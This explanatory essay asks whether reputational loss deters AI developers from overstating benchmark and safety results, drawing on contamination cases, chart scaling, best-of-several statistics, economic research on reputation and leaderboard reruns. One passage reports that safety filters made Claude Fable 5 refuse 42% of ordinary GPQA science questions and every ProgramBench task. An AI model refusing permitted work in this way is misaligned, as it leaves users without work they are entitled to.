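# Does reputational damage deter AI developers from overstating evaluation results?

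## What counts as overstating an evaluation result

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models publish most of the test results that others use to judge those models. When a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google launches a model, its announcement includes scores for tasks such as programming, mathematics and office work. Customers use the scores to choose a supplier, and investors and officials use them to follow how fast the technology is advancing. Some published results have made a model look more capable or safer than it was. A developer that publishes such a result risks its reputation, but determining whether that risk deters developers first requires deciding which results count as overstated.

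### How developers test models and publish the results

An *evaluation* is any test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models are tested on the same questions. The score is often the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Academics, companies and non-profit groups write benchmarks. A *leaderboard* ranks models publicly, by benchmark score or by users' votes, and some leaderboard operators check the scores themselves. One such operator is ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the scores it verified for an Anthropic model, including 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of novel problems.

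Whoever tests a model must choose its *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, budgets and retry rules under which it works. Developers tend to describe the harness in small print. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its launch post of 24 July 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that it ran one coding benchmark internally, averaged five attempts per task, and had an older model, Opus 4.8, take over whenever safety filters refused a request.

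A new model also comes with a longer document, called a *model card* or system card, in which the developer reports on testing and risks. The developer often gives overall judgements there as well as scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic says it had assessed another of its models, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" (alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it), and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

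Researchers used to announce record scores in peer-reviewed papers, but companies now mostly announce them in press releases and blogs, according to Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They found 231 benchmarks in the launch announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer comparing two new models will therefore often find no benchmark reported for both.

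Developers also write some of the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model; OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Developers also label the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the release posts presented it as one, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Developers leave those topics to their model cards, which the study did not cover. The data show that developers control much of how their results are presented. But they cover only one year, so they cannot show when the move away from journals happened, and an unusual choice of benchmark is not proof of anything improper.

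### Overstatement, fraud, error and flawed benchmarks

An *overstatement* is a published result or conclusion that leads a reasonable reader to think a model is better or safer than the developer's evidence shows. A reasonable reader reads the footnotes with ordinary care but cannot see the developer's files. The developer's evidence includes unpublished runs, so an accurate number can be an overstatement if the developer has other results that would change how a reader interprets it.

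Unlike fraud, overstatement as defined here does not require intent. Someone committing fraud knows that a claim is false or misleading and wants somebody to rely on it. An engineer who accidentally mislabels a chart does not intend to deceive anyone, but readers may come away with the same false belief.

Honest errors can overstate or understate a model's results. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis*, by the EvalEval Coalition, describes a bar chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The bar for the new model's 52.8% on a coding benchmark was taller than the bar for the 69.1% scored by its predecessor, o3. The chart overstated GPT-5's result, very probably by mistake, and OpenAI corrected it. Anthropic later replaced a launch chart of Claude Sonnet 5's results on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. It said the original had understated the model by using a simpler method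 than its standard one, according to Schmalbach in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*. The new harness allowed up to ten million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the chart's cost axis now ran to $50 instead of about $10. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the first chart was wrong but did not overstate the result. Schmalbach objects that readers could not check the explanation, because Anthropic did not publish the old and new data side by side.

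A flawed benchmark is a different matter, because the fault lies in the test and affects every developer that uses it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was one of the most popular benchmarks of 2025. In July of that year, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues note that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in launch announcements came after that review. Nearly half the year remained at that point, so the figure shows only that the criticism did not deter developers from using the benchmark. A developer that accurately reports its score on this exam has not overstated its result, unless it knows that its model gained from the wrong answers and does not disclose this.

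### Six forms of overstatement

Overstatement takes at least six forms. The examples are invented.

- *A false number.* A developer measures 61% on a coding benchmark and prints 71%.
- *A variant that users cannot get.* A developer tops a leaderboard with a version tuned to please voters, then ships another version under the same name.
- *The best of many attempts, reported as typical.* A model proves a theorem once in twenty tries, and the launch post says that it "can prove" the theorem.
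- *Selective reporting.* A developer runs twelve benchmarks, leads on four and publishes those four.
- *An unequal comparison.* A developer allows its own model an hour per task and its rival's model five minutes.
- *An unsupported safety conclusion.* A model refuses all fifty harmful requests in a test, and the developer calls it safe against misuse.

Only the false number requires a developer to publish something untrue. The other forms rely on omission, and most differ only by degree from ordinary practice. An unsupported safety conclusion, for example, can rest on a real result, such as a model refusing fifty harmful requests out of fifty. But a model that complied with one harmful request in twenty would still pass that test about 8% of the time, and the fifty requests may look nothing like the ones a determined attacker would try.

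Claude Fable 5 raised the question of which variant of a model a score describes. Anthropic's safety filters made the model refuse some test prompts or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a score taken without the filters describes a version the public cannot use, while a score taken with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused 42% of the questions on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and every task on the programming test ProgramBench. A developer could fairly publish either kind of score, provided it explains which kind it is.

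Comparisons are rarely equal in every respect, partly because developers copy rivals' figures from the rivals' own posts. The software company Cursor did this for two benchmarks in its July 2026 launch post for Grok 4.5. For a third, it used a rival score from an internal run, and it explained both choices in a footnote. The number of tasks can also differ. When OpenAI corrected its GPT-5 chart, it added that the coding score came from 477 tasks rather than the full 500, PC Gamer noted. Counting the missing 23 as failures would lower a score of 75% to about 71.5%, below the 74.5% of the competing Claude Opus 4.1. Nothing suggests GPT-5 would have failed all 23, but the order of the two models depended on how those tasks were counted.

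The harness matters in the same way. *Model Drop*, a newsletter review of Grok 4.5 by handyai, gives the model 62.0% on a version of the coding benchmark DeepSWE that the provider ran and 53% on one with a neutral harness. The two versions are numbered 1.0 and 1.1, so the harness may not account for the whole nine-point gap.

### How much the best of several is worth

The highest of several noisy measurements is too high on average, even when the things measured are equally good. Reporting the best of several attempts therefore tends to overstate the result, even though the developer did obtain that score.

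Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, all equally good, and each has a 60% chance of solving any task on a benchmark of 500. By luck some will score above 60% and some below. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The developer can therefore expect its best variant to score about 60 + 1.54 × 2.2 = 63.4%. If it ran that variant again, the expected score would be 60%.

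| Equally good variants tried | Expected best score, 500 tasks | Expected best score, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| 50 | 64.9% | 71.0% |

Reporting only the best of several model variants inflates scores most on short benchmarks. AIME 2025, for example, has 30 questions. If a developer runs ten equally good variants once each, and each variant's long-run average is 18 correct answers (60%), the best score will on average be about 22 (73%). Developers can reduce this effect by averaging each variant's score over many runs.

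The calculation exaggerates the noise because it assumes that every task is equally hard. If each variant instead always solves 200 of the 500 tasks, always fails 100 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points and the expected best score of ten variants falls to 62.2%. That smaller gain is still useful when scores are close together. On Cursor's leaderboard for its coding benchmark, CursorBench 3.2, only 3.2 points separate sixth place from fifteenth, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

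Retries on each task have a much stronger effect. A model that solves every task 30% of the time will average 30% however often the developer repeats the test. If the developer gives it five tries and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Both measurements are legitimate, and a user who can check answers quickly may care more about the second. The second figure overstates the model's performance only when readers take it for the score on one try. Anthropic's footnote on averaging five attempts rules out that reading for the benchmark it covers. Developers who test several variants can avoid overstatement just as simply by choosing the best one on one set of tasks and publishing its score on another.

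### A contaminated score with a footnote

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It had trained the model jointly with Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this was SpaceXAI's first release since it went public and acquired Cursor. CursorBench is Cursor's internal test suite. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, describes the suite's tasks as ambiguous, multi-file problems from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor therefore wrote and ran the test, and also helped train one of the models it tested.

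Cursor disclosed in a footnote to its launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left the benchmark out of the post. Cursor said the size of the advantage was unclear. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is usually called *contamination*. The snapshot might have contained finished solutions to some tasks, or it might only have made the model familiar with the files. handyai wrote that the training set had "memorized the answers", which is a stronger claim than Cursor made.

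Cursor did publish the score elsewhere. Its leaderboard ranks Grok 4.5 at high effort seventh of 53 entries, with a score of 66.7%. The entry has an asterisk and a note that repeats the disclosure.

Other benchmarks give only a weak idea of how much the contamination raised Grok 4.5's CursorBench score. On CursorBench, Grok 4.5 beats Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 4.4 points when each runs at its best listed setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, it trails Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points in the figures handyai collected, which would fit a contaminated CursorBench score. But on Terminal-Bench, another coding test, it leads by 4.4 points with no known contamination. Grok 4.5 also learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor users' data, which could have improved its real ability at Cursor's kind of task.

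Whether disclosure fixes the problem depends on where the reader looks. The launch post doesn't overstate the result, because it omits the score and explains why. A careful reader of the leaderboard learns which way the score is wrong but not by how much, and so cannot correct for it. The score there is properly qualified, but the rank is harder to defend, because Cursor has no evidence that an uncontaminated Grok 4.5 would come seventh, and it could have listed the model without a rank.

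The warning is sometimes missing outside those two pages. The caption on Cursor's product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* includes CursorBench among the results shown, without a caveat. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's leaderboard, and its list of what it carries over includes the score, effort level, cost, tokens and steps, but not the warning. However, the tracking site LLM Reference attaches Cursor's disclosure to the Grok 4.5 entries and does not treat them as "neutral winner evidence".

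The score also affects what other developers can claim. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that on CursorBench 3.2, at the three highest effort settings, Opus 5 performed better at a given cost than all other models. Cursor's leaderboard shows Opus 5 at high effort scoring 66.7% at $3.91 a task, and Grok 4.5 scoring the same 66.7% at $1.51. At that setting, Anthropic's claim clearly holds if Grok 4.5 is excluded as contaminated. If Grok 4.5 is included, the claim depends on a difference in score too small for the table to show.

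Cursor has since moved to a new version of the test, CursorBench 4.1, and reports a score of 48.6% on it for the later Grok 4.7. Because the test changed, comparing this score with the old one can't show how much the contamination raised the old score.

### A launch chart with a dramatic scale

The other hard case concerns the charts for Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the official results and said of a graph for the coding benchmark FrontierCode, "The scale here makes this look more dramatic than it is".

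A chart's scale can overstate a result even when every number is correct. If two scores from Cursor's leaderboard, 70.5% and 67.2%, are drawn as bars on an axis that starts at zero, the first bar is 5% taller. On an axis that starts at 65%, it is two and a half times as tall. Colour can have a similar effect when a designer prints one model's line in a bright shade and its rivals' lines in grey. There are decent reasons for both choices. For example, a chart of close scores is nearly unreadable on a full axis.

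However, the FrontierCode graph seems to have dramatised a weakness. Mowshowitz presents it as an example of Opus 5 doing worse when given more effort, and reports the explanation that at high effort the model did unrequested work and lost marks for it. The curve looked normal once this was corrected for. If so, the scale made Opus 5 look worse than it was, and the graph does not count as an overstatement, whatever its designer intended.

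His other complaint comes closer to describing an overstatement. He found it "a bit weird" that Anthropic picked among the scores of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, when Opus 5 did not lead on all of that firm's tests. This is selective reporting. But Opus 5 did come first on the firm's overall index, with 61, so a reader who saw only the chosen scores would not have been far wrong about its standing there. A different index, from Vals AI, put it second, slightly behind Fable 5. The selection may have made Opus 5 look a little better, but on this evidence it is hard to call that an overstatement.

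The definition of overstating should not depend on intent, because outsiders can compare a chart with the figures behind it but can seldom learn why somebody chose an axis. If intent were required, a developer could answer any complaint by saying it was rushed. The bars in OpenAI's GPT-5 charts misled people regardless of how they came about. It may seem harsh to put a careless designer in the same class as a cheat, but intent still matters for how much blame a developer deserves and for what the fear of blame can accomplish. A company can choose not to hide bad results, but it can only reduce mistakes, for example by paying someone to check the charts before they go out.

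## How a lost reputation can deter, and what other markets show

Fear of blame can restrain a developer only if blame would harm it. Economists have studied this kind of restraint in ordinary markets where buyers cannot check the goods before paying or take the seller to court afterwards. They concluded that sellers still deliver the quality they promised because they want buyers to trust them next time, but only when that trust is profitable enough.

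### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much profit that takes. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. They also made it easy for buyers to punish a cheat, by assuming that buyers know which firm made each product, share what they learn at no cost and never forget. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses every later sale of goods that buyers cannot check in advance, and it cannot start again in the same industry under a new name.

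Even buyers this well informed cannot keep a firm honest if its price covers only its costs and a normal return. Such a firm loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can gain by selling poor goods once at the price of good ones. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for the quality they can check. A firm has a reason to stay honest only if the profit beyond a normal return on all its future honest sales is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

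Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, put a similar condition into a simple formula. Suppose a good item costs c to make, and the worst item that a seller can pass off as good costs c₀. The price of a good item is p, and the interest rate per period is r. A firm that cheats once and then leaves the market earns p − c₀. An honest firm earns p − c in this period and in every later one, which is worth (1 + r)/r × (p − c) today. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

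p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

If honest production costs $100, cheating costs $60, and the interest rate is 10% per period, the price must be at least $104 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, a cheat makes $44 once, while an honest seller makes $4 every period, starting now, which has a present value of $44.

A margin of $4 is enough here because buyers always discover poor quality after one period. Shapiro also showed that the margin must be larger when buyers are slower or less certain to notice. In this example, it must rise to about $18.56 if they take four periods, and to $40 if they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing in each period. He gave safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. The margin also repays sellers for building a reputation, a point he kept in the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products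 as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

Similarly, an AI developer that overstates a result gains whatever customers and investors pay because of the exaggeration, but it risks the future profit that depends on their trust.

Some of Klein and Leffler's other results help gauge that risk. Frequent purchases strengthen the incentive to be honest because customers can leave sooner, and many users of AI models pay by the month or by usage. Expected growth also strengthens it, because the firm has more future profit to lose. But a growing market brings in customers who have not heard about past cheating, which makes cheating more profitable. A firm with many products has more at stake if customers who feel cheated by one of them stop buying the others. The incentive disappears when everyone knows that a firm is in its last period of business, but it may remain if the end date is uncertain. A developer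 that is about to run out of money has little to gain from protecting customers' future trust.

### The argument in five premises

Klein and Leffler's buyers are far better informed than any real customer of an AI developer. To apply their account to overstated evaluation results, one has to turn their assumptions into premises that could be false:

1. *Exposure is likely.* Somebody discovers that a result was overstated and says so in public, and this happens often enough that a developer has to reckon with it.
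2. *Counterparties learn of it and believe it.* A *counterparty* is someone who deals with the developer and can change the terms, such as a customer, investor, employee or supplier. A correction that only benchmark specialists read does not meet this condition.
3. *They change their terms.* Customers buy less or insist on a lower price, investors want a larger share for the same money, and staff leave or ask for higher pay. What a firm loses because counterparties trust it less is its *reputational penalty*. Fines and damages are separate.
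4. *The loss exceeds the gain.* The developer must expect to lose more than it gains, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.
5. *Whoever decides to overstate bears or foresees the loss.* A penalty that falls on shareholders next year will not stop an employee who neither shares in it nor thinks about it.

The argument needs all five premises. Klein and Leffler assumed four of them and showed that the remaining one, the comparison of loss and gain, depends on the price. In AI, those four are also open to doubt, and they may hold for some claims but not others.

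### What firms lost for false accounts

There are good measurements of the reputational losses firms suffer for false accounts, but no comparable ones for AI developers. Like evaluation results, accounts are figures that a firm produces itself and outsiders use to judge its worth. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2002. They had the share prices and accounting data they needed for 384 of the firms.

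For each of these firms, Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal changes in the share price, meaning changes beyond the movement of the whole market, on the days when news of the misconduct came out. The average fall was 38%. Part of such a fall only corrects an inflated price. Suppose investors value a firm with $100 of assets at $150, and its managers then falsely report assets of $110, which raises the value to $165. When the truth comes out, the first $15 of any fall returns the firm to the value it would have had with accurate accounts. The researchers estimated this correction from the assets that the firms later wrote off. They subtracted it, along with fines and class-action settlements, from the total loss and attributed the remainder to lost reputation.

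When a firm was exposed, it lost every dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus another $3.08 for each of those dollars. Of that $3.08, $2.71 came from damage to its reputation and $0.36 from legal penalties (the remaining cent is due to rounding). Among the 194 firms that survived the process as independent companies, the reputational loss was $3.83 per dollar of inflated value.

Because the reputational figure is a remainder, it includes every cost that nobody measured separately. Karpoff and colleagues say it covers the management time spent on investigations and the cost of new internal controls, which a firm would bear even if its customers trusted it as much as before. The figure also comes from totals across all the firms, so the largest cases dominate it. The mean loss was $397 million, while the median was only $21 million. Two things push the estimate down. Karpoff and colleagues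 deliberately used a high figure for the correction, and they could not observe losses at firms whose shares had already stopped trading. Even when they raised the correction by half, the reputational loss was more than five times the legal penalties.

One of their secondary findings was that reputation made up a larger part of the loss at firms that spent money on research and development, although the statistical evidence for this was only moderate. Such firms depend more on promises that are hard to write into a contract, so they have more to lose when people stop believing them. This matters for AI because AI developers are research-heavy firms of this kind.

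### The break-even chance of exposure

These figures make it possible to calculate how likely exposure must be before misreporting stops paying. Let x be the chance of exposure. A firm that inflates its value by a dollar keeps the dollar if nobody finds out. If somebody does, it loses the dollar again and is $3.08 worse off than if it had been honest. Its expected gain is

(1 − x) × $1 − x × $3.08 = $1 − $4.08x.

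The expected gain is zero when x, the chance of exposure, is 1/4.08, or about 25%. If legal penalties were the only further loss, the expected gain would be $1 − $1.36x, and the break-even chance would be 1/1.36, or about 74%. A firm that cared only about fines and settlements would thus find a 50% chance of exposure worth taking. If it also counted the reputational loss, it would expect to lose $1.04 for every dollar of inflation at that same risk.

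Karpoff and colleagues made a very rough estimate of the actual chance. The number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts over the same years. If half of those restatements were innocent, the figure would be 80%. Both figures are well above 25%, but they probably overstate the risk a dishonest firm faces, because misreporting that no one noticed may have led to neither an enforcement action nor a restatement. If the risk was that high, the firms in the sample were making a very bad bet. Perhaps their managers thought they would escape, or gained from the inflated share price in ways that other shareholders did not.

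The break-even chance also changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| Reputational and legal losses as measured | 25% |
| Exposure comes three years later, with interest at 10% a year | 33% |
| The firm keeps the dollar after exposure | 32% |
| Reputational loss half as large | 37% |
| Reputational loss one tenth as large | 61% |
| Legal penalties only | 74% |

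An AI developer that overstates its results may well keep much of what it gains. A customer who signed a one-year contract because of a benchmark score will usually keep paying until the contract ends, and an investor who bought new shares cannot easily return them. If a firm keeps its gain and faces only the measured legal penalties, it loses at most $0.36 for each dollar gained. Misreporting then pays even when exposure is certain, and only damage to the firm's reputation can deter it.

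The calculation assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, that the inflated dollar is a real gain, and that every case has the average consequences. The dollar is a real gain only if the firm or its owners can use it, for instance by selling shares. The average already includes firms whose customers and lenders hardly reacted, so x is only the chance of exposure and needs no further discount for customers who don't react.

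A bigger problem is that the sample contains only firms that the authorities caught and pursued. If the cases that escape are milder, exposure would cost those firms less, and their break-even chance would be higher. There is some evidence that milder cases do cost less. Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses in a large study of corporate lawsuits than earlier work had found, and Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) suggest in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* that this may be because the study included less serious cases. Publishing only four favourable benchmark results out of twelve is much milder than falsifying accounts, so the lower rows of the table may be a better guide to such conduct than the 25%.

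One cannot cleanly separate the legal penalty from the reputational one, because official action also tells the market what a firm did. A 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that opponents of legal intervention underestimate how much it helps the market to discipline itself.

### When the victims are strangers

False accounts mislead investors and lenders, who can respond by changing the terms on which they deal with the firm. Many other kinds of misconduct harm *third parties*, people who have no dealings with the firm. Someone who lives downstream from a chemical plant may suffer from its waste without having bought its products or shares, and so has no business to take elsewhere.

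Pollution seems to carry almost no reputational penalty. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) compared the falls in companies' share prices after environmental violations with the fines, damages and clean-up costs that followed. The sample had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, 148 of them with documented fines, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the falls were about as large as the legal penalties, so lost reputation explains little of them.

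Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They then extended it to more recent cases, where share prices fell by less and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the firms. The data give no sign that polluters suffered more in those years, even though investors had been paying more attention to corporate responsibility.

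Pollution and accounting fraud differ in much more than who gets hurt, so comparing them leaves room for other explanations. Armour and colleagues compared cases with different victims within a single enforcement system, using penalties that the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange imposed on listed companies between 2001 and early 2011. At that time, both bodies normally said nothing until an investigation was over, then published their findings and the penalty together, so investors usually learned everything on one day. In the US, news of a case can emerge over several years.

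Armour and colleagues began with 83 penalties against listed companies or their subsidiaries. They left out 28 cases in which news had leaked, and another 15 in which the amount of compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands or other news had come out at the same time. Over the three days around the announcement, share prices in the remaining 40 cases fell by an average of 1.68% more than market movements would explain. They estimated the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines.

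All of that loss came from the 26 cases in which the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products or by telling the market important news too late. Share prices in this group fell by 2.62%. In the other 14 cases, the company had wronged outsiders by neglecting checks against money laundering, failing to report transactions to the regulator or trading improperly in the market. Share prices in that group rose by 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

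Fourteen cases are too few to prove that firms lose nothing when they wrong outsiders. The statistics that Armour and colleagues report imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points, so the true average could be a loss of almost 2%. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant, and it is consistent with the research on pollution.

The loss was nine times the fine, but many of the fines were tiny. The median payment, including compensation, was 0.01% of the company's market value. The fall of 2.62% was also far smaller than the 38% fall that followed false accounts in the US. Whether a fall of that size would deter a company depends on how much it gained from the misconduct, which comparing the loss with the fine doesn't show.

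### What this predicts for AI developers

If reputation works in AI as it does in these markets, it should deter false claims about a model's capability more than false claims about its risks to the public. A customer who chooses a model for its coding score gets a worse product if the score is inflated, and an investor who relies on the score pays too much for the developer's shares, so both have a reason to withdraw their business. A claim that a model will not help anyone make a weapon matters most to the people who would be attacked if it were false, and nearly all of them are third parties who do no business with the developer.

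Reputation can deter developers from overstating some safety results as well as capability results. A bank that lets a model read its clients' files cares a great deal whether the model leaks them, so a developer that overstated how well its model protects files could lose the bank's business. Some of the people and companies that deal with developers also act on behalf of strangers. An engineer may refuse to work for a company that plays down the dangers of its models, even if the engineer is in no more danger than anyone else.

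Another reason overstated safety results might bring larger losses than pollution is that they give customers false information, which pollution does not necessarily do. Customers who learn that a developer misreported a safety test may start to question its coding scores as well. The British evidence gives this idea little support. Seven of the 14 cases with outside victims concerned failures to report transactions properly, and as a group the 14 brought no measurable loss. However, failing to report to a regulator is very different from making a false statement in a launch announcement, so disputed safety claims in AI are a better test.

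Hill (2019), in *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct*, argues that reputation could discourage more kinds of harmful conduct than it has so far. Large institutional investors already press companies to improve their environmental records and the diversity of their boards. Hill proposes that they examine business models and practices in the same way. For AI, this would mean a pension fund asking a developer for the evidence behind its safety claims. The fund would be a counterparty acting on behalf of people who aren't counterparties. But Hill is describing what investors could do, and says that the necessary first step, a principled account of what a good reputation should rule out, is a huge one. The results of Brady and colleagues are a reason for caution because they concern pollution, which investors have long had the chance to press companies about.

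### Doubts about the account

Customers may be unable to tell that a score was inflated, even after months of using the model. The developer in the earlier example tested ten equally good variants and published the best score, 63.4%, when the true rate was 60%. A customer would need to run and mark about 830 tasks, as hard as those in the benchmark, before the 3.4-point shortfall amounted to two standard deviations. Most customers have no such records, and when a model fails they cannot be sure whether to blame the model, their instructions or the difficulty of the job.

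*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson 1983) studies markets in which buyers judge quality only imperfectly, even after use. It finds that reputation still rewards quality there, because better firms lose fewer customers to disappointment and gain more through word of mouth. This partly answers the objection, but the finding is about quality rather than honesty. If customers leave when a model disappoints them, the developer of a poor model loses them even if it reported its results accurately, while the developer of a good model with a slightly inflated score loses very few. Customers can punish overstatement itself only if they compare the claim with the evidence, and they usually depend on someone else to do the testing.

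Delay also weakens the incentive. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality late. AI developers replace their models quickly, so by the time someone exposes an inflated score, the developer may be selling a newer model with new scores. Klein and Leffler ruled out this kind of fresh start by assuming that a cheat cannot return under another name. An AI developer keeps its company name across releases, so the old exposure can still hurt it. How much it hurts depends on whether customers blame the company or only the old model.

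People may also learn little from exposure that they did not already suspect. If customers assume that every developer picks its best results, they will discount all the scores, and proof that one developer did so will not change their opinion of it much. They may also be unable to find a more honest supplier. A similar effect may explain why Armour and colleagues found smaller losses at larger firms, which the market already knows more about. If so, it would weaken the idea that the biggest developers have the most to fear because they could lose sales on the most products.

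A final doubt is whether the people who decide what to publish would themselves suffer from a loss of reputation. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers maximise the firm's wealth, and Karpoff and colleagues measured shareholders' losses from accounting fraud. In related work, Karpoff and colleagues found that individuals also faced substantial penalties, but in cases that federal authorities had pursued. The person who chooses which of twelve benchmarks to publish is probably in a different position. A good launch may bring that person a bonus or promotion within weeks, while any loss of trust falls on the whole company, perhaps after the person has moved to a rival.

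## Whether overstated results are found out

A developer loses no trust over an overstated result until somebody discovers the overstatement. A false number should be the easiest kind to discover, because anyone with access to the model can run the same benchmark and compare the scores.

### Repeating a published test

Epoch AI compared its own scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection from the GPQA science questions, with the published scores. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

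| Model | Published score | Rerun score | Gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

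The gaps run from −2.7 to +2.8 points, and none is statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

The reruns had standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, and a gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A developer could therefore have added almost four points to its score, and in two cases six points, without failing the test. The developer in the earlier example, which gained 3.4 points by publishing the best of ten equally good variants, would probably have passed the test.

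Only seven of the eight published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than the rerun, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If the errors in the reruns are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, so chance could easily explain the gap. But an average inflation of three points would also fit the data.

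Reporting a false score on GPQA Diamond would also be a foolish risk, because the questions are public and multiple-choice, which makes a rerun fairly cheap and the harness less important than it is for long tasks. A developer could still raise its score by asking each question many times and counting the most common answer, but Epoch found no evidence of this. The comparison is decent evidence that large developers do not invent scores that outsiders can easily check.

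Even a perfect rerun would not reveal most other forms of overstatement. A model that learned the test questions in training will score just as well when someone else runs the test. A rerun also cannot recover results that a developer chose not to publish. In a rerun, Llama 4 Maverick scored within three points of its published GPQA result, although Meta had put a different version of the model on a public leaderboard, as the next section describes.

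### Private tests on a public leaderboard

That leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each player's strength from who beat whom. It allowed some developers to enter several unreleased models under code names and publish only the best score.

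Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to count these private entries in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They assembled records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To identify unreleased models, they collected another 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 variants on the site's leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43.

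It is harder to say how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

Their live experiment is more informative. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

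The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high by luck. Meta's variants presumably also differed in quality. A developer that picks and releases the version voters really prefer overstates its score only by the amount due to luck, but if it releases a different version under the same name, the entire score is misleading.

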